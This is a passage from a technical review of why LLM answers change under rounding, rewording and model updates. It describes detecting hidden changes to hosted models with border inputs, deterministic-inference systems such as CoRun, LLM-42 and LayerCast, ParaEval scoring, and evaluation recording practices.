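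The old version's margin alone predicts flips fairly well, about as well as the original margin predicts failures on reworded prompts, and engineers can measure it before the new version exists. But it adds almost no predictive power once the new version's confidence is known. On GPQA, adding the old margin raised the AUROC by 0.007 to 0.050, though each figure is based on only 38 to 61 flips.

The old margin was also no better than the old version's confidence, which had AUROCs between 0.737 and 0.840 on MMLU-Pro. This is unsurprising, because the two measure nearly the same thing. A margin of 1.0 means a confidence of 73% when there are only two options, but 58% when a third option is as likely as the runner-up. The two measures can therefore rank questions differently only because of how the remaining options share the probability.

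The new version's confidence has a built-in advantage in this test because, among questions the old version got right, a negative flip is a wrong answer from the new version. An AUROC of 0.83 therefore shows that the new model tends to be less confident when it is wrong, but provides little information about the update itself.

### Why prediction is harder without the answers

In normal use, nobody knows which of the old version's answers were right. When Sheng and Lu repeated the test on all the MMLU-Pro questions, the AUROC of the new version's confidence fell from 0.82–0.85 to 0.59–0.63. The AUROC of the old version's margin fell to 0.54–0.59, which is close to guessing.

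A small margin suggests that a correct answer may flip, but it also suggests that the old version's answer was already wrong, which rules out a negative flip (a change from right to wrong). In the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, the old version answered 1,755 of the 3,000 questions incorrectly. Many of those questions probably had small margins, so they take up many of the top places when questions are ranked by smallest margin.

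Even these low figures may overstate how well the signals work. Sheng and Lu's results without labels seem to ignore the direction of a relationship, so an AUROC of 0.45 in one place appears as 0.55 in another. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the weakest signals predict in the right direction.

Comparing the two versions' probabilities directly works better. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between their distributions over the options had an AUROC of 0.94 to 1.00 among questions that the old version got right, and 0.67 to 0.77 on all of MMLU-Pro. But this requires running both versions, which already shows which answers changed, and the difficulty is knowing which of the two answers is right.

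### Mathematics and programs

Confidence predicted flips less well in generated text. The AUROC of the new version's confidence ranged from 0.62 to 0.78 on GSM8K and from 0.57 to 0.68 on the harder MATH problems. Averaging confidence over the hundreds of tokens in an output can hide one bad step.

Sheng and Lu also tried measurements that compare the two versions on the same text. One of these, likelihood drift, is the average log-probability per token that the new version gives its own output, minus the average that the old version gives that output. A large value means the old version would have been unlikely to write the text. Adding likelihood drift to confidence raised the AUROC on MATH by 0.055 to 0.079 for three of the five updates and had almost no effect for the other two. On MBPP, it raised the AUROC by 0.020 to 0.103 for four of the five. On HumanEval, the effect ranged from −0.112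 to +0.215, but those figures mean little because there were only 10 to 17 flips per update.

No single measurement was best in every case. Sheng and Lu hypothesize that the best one depends on the form of the answer. They reason that confidence describes a multiple-choice answer well because the answer is a single decision, whereas a fluent and confident program can still fail because of one line. Combining several comparisons between the versions rarely did better than using the best single comparison.

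### Sending risky items back to the old version

A company could keep the old version running and use it for requests that the new one seems likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu simulated this for three combinations of update and benchmark, sending the old version the 10% of items with the highest predicted risk.

| Update and benchmark | Flips repaired using a comparison of versions | Flips repaired using new confidence | Change in accuracy using the comparison |
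|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, GSM8K | 26.7% | 40.0% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, MBPP | 30.8% | 15.4% | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2, HumanEval | 29.4% | 0.0% | +1.8 points |

Choosing items at random would repair about 10% of the flips, so each comparison did better than chance. However, the old version also gets some items wrong that the new one gets right. The change in accuracy is

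(flips repaired − improvements lost) / (number of items)

and it was clearly positive in only one case. That gain of 1.8 points amounts to about three of HumanEval's 164 programs. Sheng and Lu also chose the measurement for each case after seeing the results. The trial therefore shows that sending items back can help, but not that a company could know in advance when it would.

### Why retraining can overturn clear decisions

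At the last layer, the gap between a leading token a and a rival v is

zₐ − zᵥ = (wₐ − wᵥ) · h

where wₐ and wᵥ are the two tokens' weights and h is the hidden state (some models add a constant for each token). Rounding leaves all three almost the same, so the gap can change only a little. Retraining may change all of them. The new gap resembles the old one only to the extent that the two versions learned similar things, and no limit on the difference follows from the old margin.

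On MMLU-Pro, 24.7% to 29.3% of the old version's right answers flipped, depending on the update, because a rival option overtook the right one. The updates must therefore often change the gap between options by as much as an ordinary margin. The AUROCs of the old margin, 0.735 to 0.828, also suggest large changes. They mean that in a random pair of one flipped and one unflipped answer, the flipped one had the larger old margin about 17% to 27% of the time.

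In the update from Llama 2 to Llama 3, the relationship reversed. Llama 2's low confidence predicted which right answers would flip with an AUROC of 0.30 on MMLU-Pro, so the ones that flipped were usually the more confident ones. Llama 2 was weak on this test, and some of its confident right answers may have come from a preference for a particular letter, like the one Ok and colleagues found in Phi-3-mini. Sheng and Lu caution that there were few right answers to study.

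A new version may also learn to interpret a kind of sentence differently. Sheng and Lu describe a GSM8K problem about a teacher with five dance classes "every day, on the weekdays" and eight on Saturday. Each class has 15 students who pay $15 each. Qwen2.5 counted 25 weekday classes and reached the correct total of $7,425. Qwen3 counted one class per weekday and got $2,925. It multiplied correctly but misinterpreted the question. Sheng and Lu do not give the margin at that step, so a near-tie is possible there.

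Xie and colleagues found that such changes can affect many similar items together. They generated 500 sentence pairs for each of several grammatical patterns and asked the models whether the two sentences in each pair meant the same thing. On one pattern, which swaps active and passive sentences, the old BERT was wrong in 0.1% of cases. After updating to the larger BERT, 95.5% of cases were negative flips, averaged over five random seeds. Models tended to pass or fail almost every case of a pattern. Independent random flips at near-ties would not produce this result, but similar sentences could have similarly small margins and flip together.

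### Detecting a change from the output alone

Commercial services often return text without logits, and their output can change even if the weights stay the same. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) cite three incidents in 2025 in which altered system prompts, the hidden instructions that precede a conversation, affected xAI's chatbot Grok. They also cite Anthropic's postmortem of infrastructure bugs that made Claude's answers worse for weeks that year before the company noticed. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

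Chauvin and colleagues detect changes in a model using border inputs, which are prompts where two or more possible first output tokens are effectively tied. They prove that as the temperature approaches zero, these prompts become extremely sensitive to changes in the weights, while all other prompts become useless for detecting such changes.

The case of two candidate tokens shows why. Let m be the margin, T the temperature and p the probability of the leading token. If an update shifts the margin by a small amount δ, the probability changes by about

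p × (1 − p) × δ / T

An observer who sees only sampled tokens has to distinguish this change from random variation. The variance of a single draw is p × (1 − p). Dividing the square of the change by that variance gives the strength of the evidence in one draw:

evidence per draw ≈ p × (1 − p) × δ² / T²

At an exact tie, p is one half at every temperature, so the evidence is δ² / (4T²), which grows without limit as T falls. If one token clearly leads, 1 − p shrinks roughly as exp(−m/T), much faster than T², so the evidence approaches zero. The table gives p × (1 − p) / T², the factor that multiplies δ².

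| Temperature | Exact tie | Margin of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 0.45 |
| 0.001 | 250,000 | about 4 × 10⁻³⁸ |

The number of draws needed to detect a given small shift is inversely proportional to this factor, so at a temperature of 0.01, a margin of 0.10 needs about 5,500 times as many draws as an exact tie.

The theorem covers any number of tied tokens and any small change to the weights, except a change that raises the scores of all the tied tokens equally. In that case, the tokens remain tied and the output looks the same. Chauvin and colleagues show that almost no direction of change has this effect.

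### What happens at exactly zero

The theorem describes sampling at temperatures just above zero, where a model chooses at random between tied tokens. At exactly zero, the software breaks ties by a fixed rule, so a border input would give the same token every time if the arithmetic never varied.

In practice the output varies, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to rounding, which creates ties, and to arithmetic that differs between runs. The arithmetic noise then plays the role that temperature plays in the theorem. Suppose the noise in the margin has a standard deviation of 0.037, the typical shift that Du and colleagues measured in TinyLlama. For a prompt with a true margin of zero, the model picks each token half the time, but if an update shifts the margin by 0.10, it picks one of them more than 99% of the time.

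At temperature zero, the test depends on arithmetic that varies between runs, a defect that some engineers are trying to remove. Without that variation, each prompt would always give the same first token, and the observer would have to use a slightly higher temperature. Chauvin and colleagues found that raising the temperature makes border inputs easier to find but makes each one less sensitive.

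### The B3IT procedure

The method, which Chauvin and colleagues call B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), has an initial stage and a detection stage:

- Send the service many very short prompts, usually a single token long, three times each at temperature zero.
- Keep the prompts that produced more than one first token. These are the border inputs, and five are enough.
- Send each border input 50 times and record how often each token appears.
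- Later, send each one three more times and compare the new tokens with the recorded ones.

Trying each candidate three times takes the fewest requests to find a border input. Suppose that a share f of the candidates are border inputs, each with two equally likely tokens. Two tries on a border input return different tokens half the time, so finding one takes 2 / (f/2) = 4/f requests on average. Three tries return different tokens three quarters of the time, and the third can be skipped if the first two tokens differ, which lowers the average to 4/f − 2/3. A fourth try would save requests only if more than 75% of the candidates were border inputs.

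In the simplest version of the detection stage, the observer reports a change if any token appears in one set of samples but not in the other. If two tokens are equally likely, three new samples will all be the same token a quarter of the time, so with five such prompts, 76% of checks would raise at least one false alarm.

In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues calculated the total variation between the old and new samples for each prompt and averaged it over the five prompts. If the original split was even, the average is about 0.25 when nothing has changed and 0.5 when every prompt now yields only one of its two tokens.

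### Results on models with known changes

Chauvin and colleagues first tested B3IT on nine open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They altered the models by fine-tuning them, removing some of the weights or adding random noise, with changes that ranged from tiny to severe. Among 20,000 short prompts per model, they found between 105 and 1,182 border inputs, or 0.5% to 5.9%. They mixed the test prompts with simulated requests from other users, which made the arithmetic vary.

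B3IT detected the smallest fine-tuning change, a single training step on a single example, with an AUROC of 0.87. That is high for such a small change, but an observer who relied on a single check would still often get false alarms or miss changes.

B3IT's AUROC over all the changes was about 0.9. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, checking a service every hour at this accuracy would cost about $2.20 a year. The best competing method that used only the output reached 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. A method that reads log-probabilities did slightly better than B3IT, but many services do not provide them.

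### Results on commercial services

The researchers then searched for border inputs on 131 endpoints, each of which is one model offered by one provider, covering 78 models and 34 providers. They found at least one border input on 73% of the endpoints with 1,000 prompts per endpoint, and on 76% with 2,000. The figure rose to 78% when they included models that had to generate some reasoning first. They tested only cheap endpoints, so the result may not apply to the most expensive models.

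An earlier search of 93 endpoints, including some for better-known models, found dozens of border inputs for OpenAI's GPT-4o and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's own service. It found none for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Amazon's service in about 15,000 requests, and none for a preview of Gemini 3 Flash on either of Google's two services. The difference between the two Claude endpoints suggests that the way a provider runs a model affects how much its output varies. The search covered only the first token after very short prompts, so longer outputs may still vary on endpoints where it found no border inputs.

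Border inputs also differ between models. If a prompt was a border input on one endpoint, its odds of being one on another provider's copy of the same model were 2.4 times those of other prompts. Between different models the odds ratio was only 1.07, so an observer has to search for border inputs again for each model.

Chauvin and colleagues checked the 53 endpoints from the earlier search that had at least one border input daily for 23 days. They counted a change as persistent if the average total variation stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this condition. The threshold is high and may have missed smaller changes. For example, if a prompt's output is evenly split between two tokens and then settles on one of them, the total variation reaches only 0.5.

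One change has a confirmed cause. According to its public changelog, the provider Together AI began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many parameters, on January 29, 2026. Requesting an exact version therefore did not guarantee receiving output from it. Two other changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 on Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected requests for that model to a newer one on January 23, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest that the other two providers may have done the same. The causes of the remaining five changes are unknown.

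### What a detected change means

B3IT cannot distinguish a new model from a new system prompt, a compressed copy, different hardware or a software update, because any of these can break a tie. Variation at temperature zero comes partly from batching, so a change in how the server groups requests might also break a tie, even with the same weights. Chauvin and colleagues accept this limitation because they aim to detect any change, whatever its origin or size.

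Many endpoints also behaved differently at a temperature of exactly zero than at temperatures just above it. Chauvin and colleagues suspect that the services' software treats zero as a special case, so a result at temperature zero may come from code that other requests do not use.

The test also does not measure how much a change matters. A shift of 0.10 in the margin is enough to settle a tie, but it would leave most answers with clear winners unchanged. Replacing the whole model can settle the same tie and also change a large share of the answers. The test may miss a change that affects only later tokens or a particular kind of question. It could not run on two endpoints because the service hid the model's reasoning, including the first token.

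A user who detects a change still has to rerun their own prompts to find which answers differ, and needs the correct answers to know which differences are negative flips.

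## Tests of remedies and what they cost

Engineers can try to stabilize a model's output by removing the disturbance, by changing how software turns scores into an answer, or by retraining the model. Removing the disturbance works best, but only when it comes from the arithmetic.

### Adding numbers in the same order

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a row of four numbers to show how a server's load changes the order of additions. If the row arrives alone, the GPU divides it between two processors and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If four rows arrive together, each processor takes whole rows and adds each as ((a + b) + c) + d.

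A batch-invariant kernel adds numbers in the same order whatever the load, so any order is inefficient at some loads. Splitting every row creates needless work when the batch is full, and never splitting leaves much of the GPU idle when there is only one request.

Kernels of this kind made all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's completions identical. They were added to SGLang, an open-source serving program, in September 2025. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes tests on Qwen3-8B, each with 50 trials in which the size and contents of the batch varied. Prompts produced up to 18 different outputs each in normal mode, but only one each in deterministic mode.

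The slowdown depends heavily on the model and the software:

| Test | Program | Cost of deterministic mode |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Qwen3-8B | SGLang | 24% to 55% more time |
| Gond and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | SGLang | 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second |
| Zhao and colleagues, three large models | vLLM | up to 74% fewer tokens per second |

The second row comes from *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026). The units differ. SGLang's two faster configurations take 34% more time on average, which is equivalent to producing about 26% fewer tokens per second. Even after this conversion, the loss in the last row is much larger. Most of it comes from matrix multiplication, where the fixed order rules out the fastest methods.

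In November 2026, vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* still labeled batch invariance a beta feature. It runs on NVIDIA GPUs from the A100 generation onward and on some AMD and Intel chips, though it previously required NVIDIA's H or B series. The developers have tested it on dozens of models, including DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, SGLang's deterministic mode also works with random sampling, but one of its three most common attention programs cannot reuse stored results for prompts that begin the same way.

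Users have reason to check the guarantee on their own machines. *Batch-invariance*, a student report by Yang, In and Zhang (2025), tested vLLM's first version of the code and found that none of the small models it tried was batch-invariant. The report did not test the model that the developers had used, and the code has changed since.

### Keeping the batch the same size

Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, avoids most of the special kernels by keeping the batch size fixed. At a fixed size, ordinary kernels usually give a request the same result wherever it sits in the batch. CoRun therefore processes each prompt alone and then generates text in batches of exactly 256, filling empty places with dummy tokens. It replaces the few operations whose results still depend on position.

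CoRun produced 15% to 324% more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. It suits large evaluations, which keep most of the batch's 256 slots busy. With only one active request, it was slower than batch-invariant kernels when the batch had more than 64 slots.

In a small direct test of CoRun's repeatability, Zhao and colleagues ran 32 prompts on each of three models, alone and in a batch of 32, and all the tokens and their log-probabilities matched. But each output had at most eight tokens, and Yuan and colleagues found that BF16 outputs typically first diverged after dozens of tokens. Confidence in CoRun therefore rests mainly on a proof, which assumes that the kernels behave as described. The matching log-probabilities support that assumption, since rounding differences would probably have changed them before changing a token.

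### Checking tokens and going back

LLM-42, which Gond and colleagues built on SGLang, lets the fast kernels generate text and then corrects any tokens that might vary between runs:

- The server processes the prompt without mixing it with other prompts, so the first output token is repeatable.
- Fast kernels generate a group of further tokens, for example 64, in ordinary batches.
- The model processes the whole group again in one pass of fixed size, which rounds in the same way every time.
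- The server keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the one from the checking pass, and discards the rest.
- The KV cache entries from the checking pass replace those from the fast pass.

The last step matters even if all the tokens match. Du and colleagues found that small differences stored in the cache can help cause a flip later.

Checking is relatively fast because a model can process many known tokens at once but must generate new ones one at a time. Mismatches are also infrequent. In one test with Llama-3.1-8B, outputs typically matched a reference run for hundreds of tokens before diverging.

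Larger groups make each check more efficient but waste more work after a mismatch. The server recomputed 6.8% of tokens with groups of 32 tokens and 46.4% with groups of 256. Gond and colleagues therefore check small groups from several requests in the same pass.

LLM-42's main advantage is that it runs its checks only on requests that need repeatable output. In one test, 11 requests ran together and only one needed it. SGLang's deterministic mode slowed all of them, reducing total throughput from 931 to about 415 tokens per second, compared with 911 for LLM-42.

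Results for LLM-42 conflict when every request needs repeatable output. Gond and colleagues found it faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight workloads and 6% slower in the other. Zhao and colleagues found it slower than both CoRun and vLLM's batch-invariant mode. They ran up to 256 requests at a time, which makes checks very frequent. In their tests, the server discarded 18% of the fast tokens for Qwen3-8B and 45% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which sends each token through a few of many subnetworks. A tiny rounding difference can change which subnetworks the model uses, causing a much larger error. Each group tested its own system against a rival, so operators would do well to measure both on the intended workload.

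LLM-42 is still a research prototype. Each check briefly pauses all requests, and the system cannot share stored results between prompts. Zhao and colleagues describe a related system, MarginGate, that saves work by checking only when the margin is small.

### Making the rounding finer

LayerCast, from Yuan and colleagues, reduces rounding errors instead of making them reproducible. It stores the weights in BF16 but converts them to FP32, one layer at a time, just before each multiplication. Yuan and colleagues tested it on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with two or four A100 GPUs and three batch sizes. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy across the six combinations of GPU count and batch size.

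| Test | BF16 | LayerCast | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 36.7% to 53.3% | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| MATH500 | 85.4% to 88.6% | 86.6% to 86.8% | 86.6% to 87.0% |
| LiveCodeBench-Easy | 69.8% to 74.2% | 73.1% to 74.2% | 73.1% to 73.6% |
| LiveCodeBench-Medium | 27.2% to 32.0% | 29.6% to 30.6% | 30.1% to 30.6% |

Fewer than 3.4% of outputs diverged with LayerCast, compared with more than 90% in BF16. Some still diverged because the order of additions varies and FP32 also rounds, but the remaining near-ties are much rarer. When Du and colleagues used 16-bit storage with 32-bit calculation, only 88% of outputs matched, but they compared two copies whose weights they had rounded differently. LayerCast uses the same stored weights in every run.

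LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full FP32. It is probably not much faster, because it still does the multiplications in FP32. Full FP32 takes about twice as long as BF16. Yuan and colleagues released LayerCast as a patch for vLLM.

LayerCast is useful when the number of GPUs may differ between runs. Zhao and colleagues say that CoRun's guarantee does not cover that case, or changes to the hardware, kernel version or number format. They describe separate kernels that add numbers in the same tree order however many GPUs share the work.

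### What repeatable arithmetic leaves unsolved

None of these methods helps with a reworded prompt or a new model version. With perfectly repeatable arithmetic, MedGemma-4B would still give contradictory answers about the pleural effusion when the question was reworded, and it would give the same contradictory answers on every run.

Near-ties also remain in the model. If "eggs" leads "butter" by 0.03, a deterministic server always outputs "eggs", but the next kernel update may switch every future run to "butter". An evaluator can no longer tell that the choice was close by repeating the run, and has to look at the margin instead.

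### Breaking ties by a fixed rule

Changing the rule that picks the token cannot remove near-ties, because every rule has a boundary where the choice switches from one token to another. SGLang, like PyTorch, breaks exact ties by taking the first of the equal tokens, but this does not help if rounding raises one score by a single step.

A wider tie-breaking rule has the same weakness. Suppose the software picks the token with the lower vocabulary number whenever the top two are within 0.10, and "butter" has the lower number. If "eggs" leads by 0.09, the software picks "butter", but if rounding widens the lead to 0.11, it picks "eggs". Rounding can now change the choice when the margin is near 0.10 instead of near zero. Margins near 0.10 are about as common as margins near zero, so the rule would prevent few flips.

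### Scoring several phrasings of each answer

On many multiple-choice tests, the software compares how probable the model finds the full text of each option. An option can then lose because its wording is unusual, even if the model favors its meaning. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, propose a method called ParaEval, which scores the original option and up to five paraphrases and keeps the best result:

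score of option i = the largest log P(phrasing j of option i | question) over all j

The model's answer is the option with the highest score. Wrong options get paraphrases too, since giving paraphrases only to the right option would inflate accuracy.

To test the method, the researchers trained English models on a set of documents and Spanish models on a machine translation of them. The models should have learned nearly the same facts, so a large gap between their scores probably reflects wording. The table shows examples of the accuracy gap (English minus Spanish, in percentage points).

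| Test | Model size | Standard scoring | ParaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 1 billion | 2.30 | 0.28 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder ones) | 3 billion | 1.88 | 0.51 |
| HellaSwag | 8 billion | 1.60 | 0.50 |
| MMLU | 8 billion | 3.40 | 0.40 |

In a second comparison, both models were trained on English text, one on the original documents and the other on a version that software had translated into Spanish and back. ParaEval cut the gap between them on ARC-Easy from 2.3 points to 0.1. On HellaSwag, the model that had trailed by 4.4 points came out 1.3 points ahead.

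ParaEval reduced the gap between English and Spanish by only 14% to 32% for existing models with 70 to 120 billion parameters. The models' developers had not matched the training data across the two languages, so much of the remaining gap may be a real difference in ability.

How the scores are combined matters as much as the paraphrases. Averaging the scores instead of taking the best one widened the ARC-Easy gap to 4.84 points. The best score indicates whether the model favors an answer in at least one wording, whereas the average also falls when the model finds other wordings improbable.

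ParaEval makes comparisons between models fairer, but it doesn't make individual answers more stable. On ARC-Easy, switching to it corrected 102 of the English model's answers and made 149 correct ones wrong. In one of those 149 cases, the right option was "They slow down" and a wrong one was "They speed up". Their best phrasings were "Their speed decreases", with a log-probability of −8.2, and "Their speed increases", with −8.1, so the new rule had created a near-tie with a margin of 0.1.

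The method roughly triples the number of tokens to process. For the 8-billion-parameter models, the average time for a test rose from 23 to 55 seconds. The method also requires the log-probability of text that the evaluator supplies, which many hosted services do not provide. Because it paraphrases the options but not the question, it does not test whether rewording the question changes the answer.

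### Majority votes

A majority vote needs only the text of the answers, so it works with any service. The evaluator asks the question in several wordings and takes the most common answer. This helps most when the model already leans clearly one way. Suppose two evaluators each draw their own paraphrases at random:

| Share of paraphrases that lead to "yes" | Two single answers disagree | Two votes of five disagree |
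|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 1.7% |
| 60% | 48% | 43% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

When the model is evenly split, voting has no benefit at all, and it always multiplies the cost by the number of questions asked.

Voting also discards information that averaging probabilities would keep. In the radiator example from Ok and colleagues, Phi-3-mini chose "A" in all four orders of the options, so a vote would end in a four-way tie. Averaging the probabilities over the four orders would select "heat", the right answer, because no other option received nearly as much probability when it wasn't labelled "A".

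### Deferring low-margin answers

Another option is to send answers with small margins to a person or a stronger model. This requires the logits, or at least the log-probabilities of the top two tokens. Without them, an operator can ask the same question several times and send it on if the answers differ. If the service's arithmetic is repeatable, the operator would have to reword the question each time, because repeating it exactly would give the same answer.

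In Khan and Tiwari's tests, deferring every decision with a margin below 1 would have been practical on familiar questions (4% of decisions deferred) but nearly useless on public benchmarks (59% deferred).

Deferring low-margin answers can be worthwhile even if most of them would never have flipped, because small margins are more common among wrong answers. But it misses confident answers that a paraphrase would reverse. For example, MedGemma-4B's "yes" about the pleural effusion had a margin of 8.75, too large for any practical threshold to catch.

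### Training for consistency or larger margins

Training is the only one of these approaches that changes the model's underlying token probabilities, so it could in principle help with paraphrases and model updates as well as rounding. The usual method penalizes the model when two versions of a question produce different answer probabilities. Sadanandan and Behzadan trained an adapter for MedGemma-4B and found that it made answers more consistent across paraphrases. Echterhoff and colleagues used a similar method for model updates, with large gains in one case and a slight loss in another.

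Larger margins alone do not prove a real gain, since training can produce them just by inflating the logits. Doubling every margin halves ρ(0), the density of margins near zero. The flip rate then halves if rounding shifts stay the same size, but does not change if they double too. Researchers should measure the shifts or count the flips directly, as Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty did.

Consistency can also improve for a bad reason, since a model that answers "yes" to everything never changes its answer when someone rewords the question. Accuracy on a balanced set of questions would expose this extreme case. A subtler check is to remove the evidence, as Sadanandan and Behzadan did with their gray image.

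### Whether deterministic output is desirable

Joshi and colleagues object to enforcing deterministic output at all, because a single fixed output hides what else the model might have written. A safety tester who sees the same harmless answer 1,000 times learns nothing about a harmful answer that random sampling would produce 5% of the time.

Exact replay serves other purposes. Auditors need it to find out what the system did on a particular occasion, and developers need it to reproduce bugs. vLLM also lists reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from text it generated. If the generating and training programs round differently, they assign different probabilities to the same text, which can destabilize training.

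Gond and colleagues expect only a small share of requests to require determinism, so LLM-42 leaves it off unless a user asks for it.

Seeded sampling resolves much of the dispute, because it allows varied output that anyone can replay. SGLang's version adds a random number Gᵢ to each token's logit after dividing by the temperature T, then picks the token with the largest total:

Gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ)

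where uᵢ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. With noise of this form, each token wins exactly as often as its softmax probability requires. The seed determines the values of uᵢ. Suppose the temperature is 1 and one seed gives 0.3 for "eggs" and 0.5 for "butter". The totals are 12.31 and 12.77, so "butter" wins. If another seed gives 0.8 for "eggs" and 0.5 for "butter", the totals are 14.00 and 12.77, and "eggs" wins. Each seed always gives the same result as long as the logits are the same.

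The totals can also be nearly tied, so seeded sampling still needs repeatable arithmetic. LMSYS combined seeded sampling with repeatable arithmetic and got identical curves from two training runs of Qwen3-8B.

With this method, a researcher can draw 100 answers using 100 recorded seeds, report how often each answer occurs, and replay any of them. Joshi and colleagues' objection still applies to evaluators who treat one greedy answer as a full description of the model.

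### What an evaluation should record

Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several answers to each question, if the budget allows, and reporting the average accuracy, the average length and error bars. For a single greedy run, they recommend FP32. Sampling more answers reduced the variation between computer configurations. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16 on AIME'24, the standard deviation of the average accuracy was 1.7 points with 16 answers per question and 0.4 with 64. In FP32 it was 0.7 with 64 answers, so much of the variation with 64 answers probably came from random sampling, not rounding.

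Anyone who wants to reproduce a result, or find out why it changed, needs these details:

- The number formats of the weights, the calculations and the KV cache.
- The type and number of GPUs, the serving program and its version, and whether its deterministic mode was on.
- The batch size or, on a shared server, the maximum number of simultaneous requests.
- The exact prompt, including any system prompt and the order of the answer options, and the seeds if the answers were random samples.
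- The log-probabilities of the top two tokens at the step that decides the answer or, for long texts, at every step.
- The answer to every item, not just the average score.

Users of a hosted service cannot learn most of the first three. They can record the date, the provider and the model name, and send some prompts more than once to measure how much the output varies.

The margins show which answers ordinary rounding could have changed. If two runs differ at a step where the margin was 0.03, rounding is a plausible cause. If the margin was 6, the evaluator should look for a change in the prompt or the model.

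The individual answers show whether a change in the average is larger than chance would produce. If G items go from wrong to right and L go from right to wrong, out of N, then

change in score = (G − L) / N

and, if the items are independent and there is no real difference, its standard error is about √(G + L) / N. For the English model on ARC-Easy, ParaEval produced 102 gains and 149 losses. The difference is −47 items, with a standard error of about 16, so it is unlikely to be chance. For the Spanish model there were 126 gains and 124 losses, a difference of only 2 items with the same standard error. An evaluator who saved only the average scores would have no way to do this calculation, and would not know that about 250 answers had changed in each language.
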